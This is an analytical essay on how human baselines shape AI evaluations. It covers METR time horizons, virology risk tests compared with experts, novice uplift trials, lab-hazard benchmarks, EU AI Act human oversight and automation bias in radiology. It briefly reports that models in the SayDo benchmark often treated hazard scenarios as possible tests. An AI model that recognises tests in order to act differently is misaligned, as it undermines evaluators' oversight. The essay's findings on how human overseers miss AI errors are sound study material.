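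In May 2026, METR added a warning to its results page: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". According to Tokenfeed's *the benchmarks have blinked first*, METR added it when publishing a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. To locate a horizon, METR needs tasks that the model mostly fails, and none of its tasks was longer than 30 hours. The few tasks near that limit are also the ones whose human times are mostly estimates.

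The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones. Timing people on such tasks would be very expensive. If half of all attempts failed near the end, four successes on one 100-hour task would take about 800 hours, nearly a third of the 2,529 hours recorded for the 2025 study.

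### Which way the human times are wrong

Leaving out failed attempts shortens the recorded times, because slow people are more likely to give up. Suppose four people would need 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours for a task, and the slower two quit after five hours. The geometric mean of the two successful times is 2.8 hours, compared with 5.7 hours if all four had finished. Kwa and colleagues accept that this bias makes models look worse than they are, especially on long tasks, where often fewer than half of human attempts succeeded.

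They defend leaving the failures out on the grounds that many had causes that do not apply to a model. Some people lacked expertise in the field or got bored. The pay scheme also rewarded people for guessing or for giving up early and moving on to an easier task, much as in the ARC-AGI-3 games. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the human data and found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

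Unfamiliarity with the code has the opposite effect, which may be much larger. Kwa and colleagues took a few real repair jobs from METR's software and compared contractors with the people who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113 minutes, and the contractor's version still needed changes. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, though only four jobs have times for both groups.

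The models' results on these jobs fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. One job, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer about 5 minutes and a contractor 93 minutes, and three models failed it in about 30 attempts. METR therefore advises reading a "two-hour task" as one that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours. It says its times probably overestimate how long an expert needs, because professionals usually know the background to their work.

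Other errors are harder to estimate. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer, so short tasks look longer. METR's contractors are probably more skilled than the average software engineer, which makes all tasks look shorter. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3.

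Kwa and colleagues also calculated a horizon for the contractors themselves, based on their successes and failures. It was about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 had already exceeded it, with a horizon of about 110 minutes. The team considers the human figure artificially low, for the same reasons that it left failures out of the timings. But the figure also means that a model with an eight-hour horizon succeeds at eight-hour tasks more often than the contractors did. A horizon places a model on a scale of task difficulty, but METR has no reliable human success rate to compare it with.

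### What the errors do to the horizon and the trend

In the 2025 study, the longest horizon among leading models doubled about every seven months, starting from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019. Time Horizon 1.1 gives a doubling time of 131 days, or a little over four months, for models released since 2023. With the older tasks, the doubling time for the same period was 165 days.

Suppose every recorded time is twice what an expert familiar with the project would need. Halving t in the formula also halves h, because log(h/2) − log(t/2) equals log h − log t. A 16-hour horizon becomes 8 hours, and every other model's horizon halves too, so the doubling time is unchanged and each milestone arrives one doubling later. If the recorded times were 5 to 18 times too long, the 16-hour horizon would fall to between 53 minutes and 3.2 hours. With a four-month doubling time, milestones would arrive 9 to 17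 months later.

An error that changes with task length also alters the speed of progress. Suppose the true time grows as the recorded time to the power 0.9. When the recorded time doubles, the true time grows by a factor of 2^0.9, or 1.87, which is nine-tenths of a doubling. A four-month doubling time then becomes 4/0.9, or about 4.4 months. If the two clocks agree at one minute, a recorded 16 hours (960 minutes) is 960^0.9, or 483 minutes, which is again about 8 hours. The two errors give the same horizon today and different ones later:

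| | As recorded | True time is half | True time grows as power 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon today | 16 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Doubling time | 4 months | 4 months | 4.4 months |
| Horizon in two years | 1,024 hours | 512 hours | 340 hours |

The power could also be above 1, which would mean faster progress than METR reports. With a power of 1.1, the doubling time would be 3.6 months. Discarding failed attempts pushes the power up, since it shortens the recorded times for long tasks most. So does the time people spend reading instructions on short tasks. Overestimating the times for long tasks would push it down. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, no variation moved the doubling time by as much as 10%. But he could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would mean that the recorded times for those tasks are too short and progress has been faster than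 it looks. He has asked METR for the data.

Kwa and colleagues' own results include a much larger distortion of this kind. They applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to public software. Other people had estimated how long each repair would take an engineer who knew the code. For the easiest repairs, the estimates averaged 3.9 minutes, but METR's contractors took 33. For repairs of one to four hours, the estimates averaged 120 minutes and the contractors took 132. With the estimated times, the doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 on METR's own tasks for models released in 2024. The estimators may have been too optimistic about easy repairs, or knowing the code may save proportionally more time on them. The comparison rests on only seven timed attempts, but it suggests that changing how researchers obtain human times could halve the doubling time.

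### Whether human time measures difficulty for a model

Some critics object to the scale itself. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4, with a time horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about an hour, so some of the rapid growth in that period may reflect the scale more than improvement in the models.

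Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, unlike the Celsius scale for temperature. Without such units, a steady doubling in task length does not show that ability is improving steadily.

Kwa and colleagues found that changing a task can make it slower for people but easier for AI. They took a task that involved finding a fact in a folder of documents, gave the files meaningless names and made the question vaguer. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original question mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. This is only one task, but it shows what may be a problem for methods such as *BRIDGE* (2026), which predicts human times from model performance instead of timing people. On the changed task, o1's higher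 score would suggest a shorter human time, although people took more than twice as long.

METR agrees that the measure does not suit every kind of work. It left a benchmark out of its main comparison across fields if human time barely predicted success for most models. In a January note on limitations, METR (2026) reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks.

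The shape of the curve is also disputed. The LessWrong discussion *how to game the metr plot* is about how much recent results depend on a small number of long tasks and on the choice of a logarithmic scale. One commenter granted that individual measurements are noisy and easy to game, but argued that six years of data and similar trends in other datasets still support exponential growth. In March, METR (2026) published its own check, in which reasonable alternative curves lowered the 50% horizon for recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The choice of tasks mattered more, often changing the estimates by a factor of two in either direction.

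Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's time horizons with those from work inside AI companies. At 80% success, METR horizons estimated from another capability index were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. If the companies' figures use the hours of their own staff, who know the code, the 5-to-18-fold difference in time between maintainers and contractors could account for much of the gap.

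METR had already noted that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole product. The November update tests some less tidy work. METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America.

### Forecasts and risk assessments that use the measure

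Kwa and colleagues used the trend to forecast when AI would reach a 50% horizon of one working month (167 hours) on software tasks. Their central estimate was mid-2029, or 2027 if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued. They point out that such forecasts depend far more on the doubling time than on the starting horizon. Starting from o1's 39 minutes, halving the horizon would delay the one-month mark by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

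The choice of starting year can matter more than the power of 0.9. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the January update, puts growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days, and calls this suggestive of a median of three years to artificial general intelligence. METR's doubling time is 131 days for models since 2023 (about 7-fold a year) and 89 days for models since 2024 (about 17-fold a year).

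Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest AI time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval contained her whole range for December, so the measurement could not show whether her forecast had already come true. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy", according to the newsletter Understanding AI. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative, though she did not take the 12 hours literally, partly because the human times for long tasks are more often guesses.

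The chart is also a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, which advises governments, according to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. But METR itself now relies more on other evidence for the strongest models. Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on a test of speeding up the training of a small language model and on information from Anthropic.

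## Biology risk tests: comparing models with specialists

AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. They can't test this directly, because letting people try to make a weapon would be dangerous and illegal. Instead, they usually ask the model written questions about laboratory work and compare its score with specialists' scores. On one widely used test, virologists average about 22% and the leading models score above 50%.

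### Why specialists are the yardstick

The main worry is that a model could help novices cause harm. Laboratory work with viruses takes years of training, and the shortage of trained people limits who could misuse it. A model that gave specialist advice to anyone who asked would weaken that limit. According to the STREAM reporting standard, by McCaslin and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic both treat the ability to help a malicious novice develop biological or chemical weapons as a sign of high risk.

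A low score on such a test is more informative than a high one. Answering questions is easier than doing the work, so a model that does badly on the questions is unlikely to be much help in a laboratory. Evaluators call this "ruling out" a capability. A model with a high score might still fail at the harder, practical part. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which science undergraduates score 60%. A model that scored below 60% would almost certainly lack the dangerous ability, while a score above 60% would be only minor evidence of the ability and a reason to test further. When a model beats specialists, then, the developer can no longer use the test to rule out the ability, but has not shown that the model has it.

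### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) comes from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The version SecureBio used in April 2026 had 322 questions, some with images, about troubleshooting virology lab work. The test concentrates on methods with both peaceful and harmful uses and leaves out openly hazardous material. Each question offers four to ten statements, and the test taker gets credit only for selecting all the correct statements and no incorrect ones.

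Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, describe how SecureBio tested the experts. They were virologists, who answered questions they had not seen before from their own sub-areas of the field. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. They scored 22.2% on average. Zhang and colleagues do not say how many experts took part, but report that the leading model of early 2025 outscored 94% of them. That percentage requires at least 16 experts, so the panel was at least four times as large as the typical one in medical imaging.

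| Test taker | Score on the VCT |
|---|---|
| Virologists | 22% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 35% |
| OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) | 44% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | about 54% |

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) includes the two early model scores, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* includes the last one. GPT-5.5 was the second model to beat every expert who had taken the test, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

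Beating "every expert" is a less exact result than it sounds, because SecureBio often gives each expert only some of the questions. On another SecureBio test, World-Class Biology, GPT-5.5 outscored everyone except one person, who had answered just two questions. Someone who answers two questions can score only 0%, 50% or 100%, so whether a model beats them depends largely on luck. Comparing a model with the average of all the experts is more reliable than ranking it against individuals.

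SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's score as 52.0% ± 0.3%. This margin comes from at least ten runs of the test and presumably shows how much the score varied between them. If the 322 questions are treated as a sample of all the questions a virologist might face, the margin grows to about 5.5 points. The 30-point lead over the experts is far larger than either margin, but the 2-point difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may not be meaningful.

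The answer format matters more. OpenAI's report on o3 used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks a single correct answer, and o1 and o3 both scored 59%. In the harder format, o3 scored 9 points higher than o1. The 22% expert score also comes from the harder format, so comparing it with the 59% would overstate o3's lead over virologists by 15 points.

### Why the experts score so low

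Virologists who answer only 22% of questions correctly about their own specialty might seem to be bad at their jobs. The scoring rule explains much of this. Suppose a question has seven statements, the middle of the range, and a virologist judges each one correctly 81% of the time. If the mistakes are unrelated, the chance of getting all seven right is 0.81⁷, or about 23%. The same calculation can be run backwards from the published scores:

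| Test taker | Whole questions right | Implied share of statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.8% | 50% |
| Novices with internet only | 5.1% | 65% |
| Virologists | 22.2% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.0% | 91% |

The real shares are probably somewhat lower, because people who know a topic tend to get all its statements right. The rule applies equally to people and models, but it turns a lead of about 10 points per statement into 30 points per question. By comparison, experts scored 65% on GPQA, where they only had to pick one of four options.

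The answers are also hard to look up. The novices in the table had up to 90 minutes per question and could use anything on the internet except AI tools, but they got only 5% right.

The experts answered questions from their own areas, so narrow specialties probably explain little of their low score. This matching should have raised their average and favoured them in the comparison with the models, since a virologist who had to answer all 322 questions, as the models did, would presumably do worse.

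The time limit works in the other direction. A virologist with a failed experiment can spend days on it and consult colleagues. The virologists in the test had reference materials, but they had no colleagues to ask and at most half an hour per question. Physicians in Microsoft's diagnosis test scored 14 points higher with reference materials than without them, which suggests how much working conditions can matter. SecureBio could measure the effect of the time limit by giving some of the same experts two hours per question.

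Disputed answers are a bigger problem here than in an ordinary exam, because one wrong label invalidates the whole question. If the official answer were wrong for 3% of statements, a fully correct response would be marked wrong on about 19% of seven-statement questions. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, but the accounts of the test cited here don't include a rate of disagreement like the one for Humanity's Last Exam.

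Model scores, however, limit how much of the experts' low scores a faulty answer key could explain. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers 13 open-weight models. On the 107 questions without images in the latest version of the VCT, the best of these models, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, and experts scored 21.1%. Even if the key were wrong on every question GLM-5.2 missed, and no expert ever matched a wrong key, the experts would have been right on only 37% (21.1/56.4) of the sound questions, still well below the model. This argument fails only if the model has learned to make the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key.

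The virologists' 22% score mostly reflects difficult questions and a strict scoring rule. More time would probably raise it, though by how much is unknown. The score is a poor measure of how well virologists do their work, since the people tested run experiments for a living.

### Novices who could use language models

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, which Scale AI and SecureBio ran together, ten people without biology training answered questions from the VCT and other tests, alternating between working with and without language models. They had backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology. A separate group of 47 people with scientific and programming backgrounds did longer computer-based tasks.

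On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Across all tests, the abstract says that models made novices 4.16 times "more accurate". That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones). Accuracy itself rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to over 17%.

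Zhang and colleagues also report that novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. They give figures for these three:

| Test | Questions used | Novices with models | Experts without models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 60 | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 40 | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 40 | 25.3% | 32.5% |

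The evidence that novices overtook experts is much weaker than the evidence that models helped them. Two participants worked on each question, and even if both had always used a model, the novices' scores would have margins of error of about 8, 11 and 10 points, from the top row to the bottom. Each margin is larger than the gap between novices and experts in the same row, so the experts' lead on molecular biology is as uncertain as the novices' lead on virology. Accounting for the small number of novices and the uncertainty in the experts' scores would make the margins wider.

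Novices had up to 90 minutes per question, at least three times as long as the experts, and only the novices had AI. The comparison therefore cannot show that AI makes up for the whole difference in training, because an expert with 90 minutes and the same models would probably have scored higher than either group. It is reasonable for the narrower purpose of testing whether a novice can now get answers as good as those a specialist gave before AI was available.

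On most tests, novices who could consult models did worse than the best model working alone. On molecular biology, that model scored 49.2%, nearly twice the novices' score. Most participants tried to check what the models told them, and about half were unsure what to do when models disagreed. Those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. A developer who tests only the model will therefore overestimate how well today's novices do with its help, though novices may learn to rely on it more.

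### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help novices with physical laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to language models and the internet, and 76 to have the internet only. Participants worked on five laboratory tasks for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, without instruction from staff. The people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

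The main outcome was finishing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models finished them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is well within what chance could produce (p = 0.759).

So few participants finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues chose its size assuming that 18.8% of the internet-only group would finish, and a survey of specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted 12%. Both human baselines were guesses far above the actual rate of 6.6%. At that rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have meant about 12% of the AI group finishing.

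Other results point to a modest benefit. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and generally got further through the steps of each one. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis was not part of the original plan, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it uses much more of the data.

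The trial compared groups of novices and tested no specialists. A novice baseline is more useful for judging risk, because the question is how much a model adds to what a person could already do with a search engine. A specialist baseline would also have shown how many trained people finish the same tasks in eight weeks. If only half of them did, the novices' 5% completion rate would look more like a sign that the tasks were very hard than a failure by the novices.

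### Why a high score is not practical help

Both studies used models from mid-2025, several of them the same. Novices' scores on the VCT rose more than fivefold with the models' help, while in the laboratory trial the improvement on a typical physical task was probably at most about 2.6-fold. The people and tasks differed, so the two figures do not measure the same thing, but a developer who had seen only the VCT result would have expected a much larger improvement in the laboratory.

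One reason is that an expert has already done part of the work in every VCT question by describing the problem in the correct technical terms, including the relevant details and listing possible answers. A novice has to notice that something has gone wrong and describe it well enough for the model to help. Novices are also less likely to recognise a wrong answer. In the laboratory trial, models often gave incorrect advice on one of the harder tasks. People with AI sent in their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but their requests were about as likely to be correct.

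Written advice also cannot replace hands-on practice. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video shows how a movement should look. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to models came to see them as less useful, while those without access became more convinced that AI would have helped.

GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. However, after trying the model on technical problems, SecureBio's scientists concluded that it gave experts meaningful help but still needed a person's input because its judgement was limited.

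### Acting before the evidence is complete

A developer can accept all of this and still add safeguards when a model beats specialists. Suppose safeguards cost $10 million a year and an attack would do $100 billion of damage. The safeguards would be worth their cost if they lowered the yearly chance of an attack by one in 10,000. No trial with 153 people could detect or rule out an effect that small, so a developer that waits for proof of practical help may never get it.

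Speed is another reason. SecureBio had early versions of GPT-5.5 for eight days in April 2026, which was long enough to run question tests many times but not to teach anyone laboratory work. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, and by then companies had released newer models. They warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

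Anthropic acted on incomplete evidence in 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. According to Zhang and colleagues, one factor was the company's own trials, in which the model gave novices notable help with planning tasks. They describe earlier trials of this kind as very small, some with eight to ten participants. OpenAI, which sorts its models by thresholds, reported in a 2026 system card that GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model with extra training in biology, met its "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability but did not reach "Critical".

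A weak human baseline does less harm in decisions about safeguards than in the sale of a medical product. If virologists would score 35% with more time, a model will pass the published baseline of 22% too early, and the developer will add safeguards sooner than necessary. This mainly harms legitimate researchers whose questions the model refuses. More seriously, a baseline this low soon stops distinguishing one model from another. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, all 13 models that Reflection AI tested scored at least 48%, compared with 31% for experts.

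### What companies disclose about the experts

Under the STREAM standard, companies should report the number of experts, their qualifications, specific fields and working conditions, and their scores with a margin of error. For full credit, a company must also disclose anything about recruitment that was likely to bias the sample, such as drawing everyone from one research group.

A company must also disclose important differences between the human test and the AI test. In the VCT, for example, each expert answered only questions from their own area, while the models answered questions from every area. The company's own report must include all of this, even if the makers of the test have published it elsewhere.

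Under STREAM, a company that has no human baseline must explain why and offer a substitute. It could ask a panel of biosecurity specialists to agree in advance on which scores would be worrying, or show that a stronger model already exists. STREAM covers only the reporting, so a company can get full marks for a badly designed test if it describes the test fully.

Reed and colleagues, who also worked on STREAM, applied it to three company reports from spring 2025 that were among the most detailed of their time. OpenAI's report on o3 and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 gave expert scores for the VCT. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. It compared the model only with earlier Gemini models and showed that it was somewhat better. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other sources to Google's chart, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and roughly level on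 the other three. They note that the added VCT comparison was uneven because Gemini was tested on the easier version.

None of the three reports stated what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. A company that hasn't said in advance what it would do if its model beat experts can decide afterwards that the result was unimportant.

Reflection AI's report on Beam, its first open-weight model, shows how a company handled the same problem in November 2026. Beam beat the expert figure on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests:

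| Test | Beam | Expert figure | How the report describes the expert figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 52% | 21.1% | Experts' accuracy on the same subset |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 61% | 31% | Above the median expert's score |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.5% | 33% | Above the median expert's score |
| World-Class Biology | 37.9% | 14% | Above the average for biologists with doctorates |

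The report documents the AI's side of the comparison well. It gives the number of questions, the scoring formula and the number of runs, and states that the tests do not measure laboratory work. It says that on two of the tests, experts answered only questions suited to their fields. But for all four expert figures, it omits how many people took part, how long they had, what they could consult and how uncertain the result is. Under STREAM's rules, the report would probably get partial credit for reporting the experts' scores and none for describing the sample or the testing conditions.

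Despite these results, Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", its term for a model that does not materially add to the threat from comparable open-weight models. This reasoning is partly persuasive, because anyone who wanted help with virology could already download GLM-5.2, which scores 4 points higher on the text-only VCT. But McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing each model with the last can have a ratcheting effect. If each release scores 2 points above the last, ten releases will add 20 points, even if none counts as a material change on its own. An expert baseline stays fixed, but these models have already passed it, so a developer who wants a fixed limit now needs a harder test or a trial that measures how much the model helps novices.

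## Deployment and oversight when the human error rate is unknown

Before a laboratory lets a language model check its experiments for hazards, its managers need to know how many hazards the staff already miss. LabSafety Bench (Zhou et al., 2026) tests how well AI models recognise laboratory hazards. According to *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026), Zhou and colleagues concluded that current models are unsafe to deploy because none scored above 70% at identifying hazards.

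### A 70% score with nothing to compare it to

The 70% looks like a round number just above the best model's score, not a standard derived from accident records or the performance of trained staff. An early version of the benchmark tested people on multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o outscored them. But the 70% comes from a more open-ended task, in which the model has to name the hazards in a described scenario, so the earlier result doesn't provide a human score for it.

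Without a human score, a laboratory can't tell whether a model that catches 70% of hazards is better or worse than its staff. If staff catch 90 of every 100 hazards, replacing their checks with the model's would mean missing 30 instead of 10. If staff catch only 50, rejecting the model and keeping their checks would mean missing 50 instead of 30.

Safety tests often report a single percentage, which, like a win rate on GDPval, leaves out how serious each mistake is. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

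*SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, adapts four LabSafety Bench scenarios to be more like ordinary work. The instruction is harmless, and the sign of danger is elsewhere, such as on a label or in the laboratory's sample records. The only safe response is to decline and tell a person. In early versions, models that met a hazard immediately often treated the scenario as a possible test, so *SayDo* now puts one or two harmless tasks first.

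A human baseline would need the same precaution. People who know they are taking a safety test will look for hazards and will probably catch more than they do during a busy shift, so the test would overstate how well staff perform at work. Gur and colleagues found the opposite effect in mammography readers, who did worse in the laboratory than in the clinic.

### When the person and the model miss the same hazards

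Radpour objects that LabSafety Bench tests the model alone, although in practice it would work alongside a researcher. A hazard then goes unnoticed only if both miss it. A model doesn't get tired or grow used to a dangerous routine, so it may catch what a tired person overlooks. Radpour therefore argues that a model that scores 60% or 70% can still make a laboratory safer.

Radpour illustrates this with a person who catches 80% of hazards and a model that catches 70%. Multiplying the two miss rates, 20% and 30%, gives 6%, so the pair would miss 6 hazards in 100 where the person alone would miss 20. The multiplication is valid only if the errors are independent, meaning that the model is no more likely to miss a hazard that the person has missed than any other. In general:

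share missed by both = share the person misses × share of those that the model also misses

The second factor can be far from the model's overall miss rate of 30%. Some hazards are hard for everyone, because the scenario mentions them only indirectly or because few people have heard of the reaction involved. The model may have learned from the same safety manuals as the researcher, and so have the same gaps. The table shows what happens if it misses 60% of the hazards that the person misses:

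| | Person misses | Share of those the model also misses | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 20% | no model | 20% |
| Independent errors | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| Shared blind spots | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| Shared blind spots, and the person relaxes | 35% | 60% | 21% |

The third row is compatible with Radpour's accuracy figures. Out of 100 hazards, the person and the model both miss 12, only the person misses 8, only the model misses 18, and both catch the other 62. The person still catches 80 and the model 70. Those scores are possible with any number of shared misses from 0 to 20, so testing the person and the model separately can't show how many misses they share.

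In the last row, the person checks less carefully because a model is also checking. The pair misses 21%, slightly more than the person did alone. If their shared blind spots stay the same, the model stops being useful once the person's own miss rate rises above a third.

Even 21% may be too optimistic. A person who relaxes will mostly miss hazards that the model did not flag, since alerts would draw their attention to the others. If all 15 extra misses were of this kind, the pair would miss 27 in 100. The upper limit is 30 in 100, the model's own miss rate, which the pair would reach if the person stopped looking and acted on every alert.

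Radpour concedes much of this. He calls correlated errors the most dangerous situation, gives uncritical deference to the model as an example, and says the gain depends on people acting on the alerts. But his table includes neither effect, and he argues that errors remain largely uncorrelated when the model only advises or audits.

He also assumes that an ordinary researcher catches 80% of hazards and a tired one on a night shift catches 50%. If the model's errors are independent of the researcher's, the model reduces the share of missed hazards by 14 percentage points for the first and 35 for the second. For a researcher who caught 95%, the reduction would be only 3.5 points. The claimed benefit therefore varies tenfold depending on the human catch rate, which nobody measured.

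Some of Radpour's evidence suggests a smaller gain. He cites clinical research in which AI support lowered diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%, a 45% reduction. In his example, the model removes 70% of the person's misses. If it removed 45%, the pair would miss 11% of hazards, close to the figure with shared blind spots. This is only a rough check because medical diagnosis is a different task, but the clinical figures come from people and AI working together.

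The calculation also leaves out false alarms, which can lead to missed hazards when they are frequent. Radpour regards them as a nuisance compared with a missed hazard, which is true of any single alarm. Suppose 10 of 1,000 laboratory steps are dangerous, and the model flags 7 of those and 10% of the safe ones. It will raise 106 alerts, of which 99 are false. A researcher who learns that most alerts are false may start to ignore them. If the researcher acts on only half of the correct alerts, the researcher and model together will miss 13% of hazards instead of 6%, even if their errors are independent.

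A useful trial would measure staff alone, the model alone, and staff with the model on the same scenarios. The results for staff with the model matter most for the deployment decision, because they reflect both the problems that both miss and any change in how carefully staff look when they have the model.

### Laws that require a human overseer

The European Union's AI Act assumes that a person can catch a system's mistakes. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and policing. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, designers must make human oversight possible while the system is in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it.

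The article also names automation bias (over-reliance on a system's output) and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that this duty will be hard to enforce. The Act places it mainly on the companies that provide the systems, although the bias also depends on task design and working conditions. For example, a hospital that gives a radiologist 20 seconds per image can undo the benefit of the provider's training material.

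Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require anyone to measure how often overseers catch the system's errors, or how often people would get the same decisions wrong without the system. A company could comply even if the reviewer with the authority to override the system almost never notices when they should.

The article sets stricter rules for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it. But the reviewers are unlikely to err independently, because they compare the same two faces, and a resemblance that caused the software's false match may well mislead both of them.

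These duties are not yet in force for high-risk systems. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the EU has deferred them to December 2027 for systems in the Act's eight listed categories, without changing the oversight obligations. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. Regulators could use the time to find out how well human review works.

### How often reviewers accept wrong advice

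In the best-known radiology experiment on this, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI system. The suggestions were in fact part of the experiment. All were correct for the first 10 mammograms, which built trust, but 12 of the other 40 mammograms had wrong suggestions.

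The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by experience. The last column is calculated from them, for a set in which 70% of the suggestions are correct:

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

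Someone who copied every suggestion would have been right on 70% of these 40 mammograms. Only the very experienced radiologists did better, by about one percentage point. In the other two groups, the radiologists' final answers were less accurate than the suggestions they were supposed to check.

However, the experiment had no unaided round, so it cannot show how the same radiologists would have done without suggestions. The 79.7% includes any help from correct suggestions, so the harm from wrong ones is probably smaller than the 60-point fall among inexperienced readers. The AI was also wrong on three mammograms in ten, which is much worse than a product a hospital would buy, though people might trust a better one more.

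*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) supplies the missing unaided round and uses a commercial AI system. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then read the same mammograms with it six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included many of the AI's mistakes: 14 cancers it had missed and 14 healthy women it had wrongly flagged.

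Of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71% (about ten) when working alone and 39% (between five and six) when using the AI. These experienced professionals showed the relaxation described in the last row of the hazard table.

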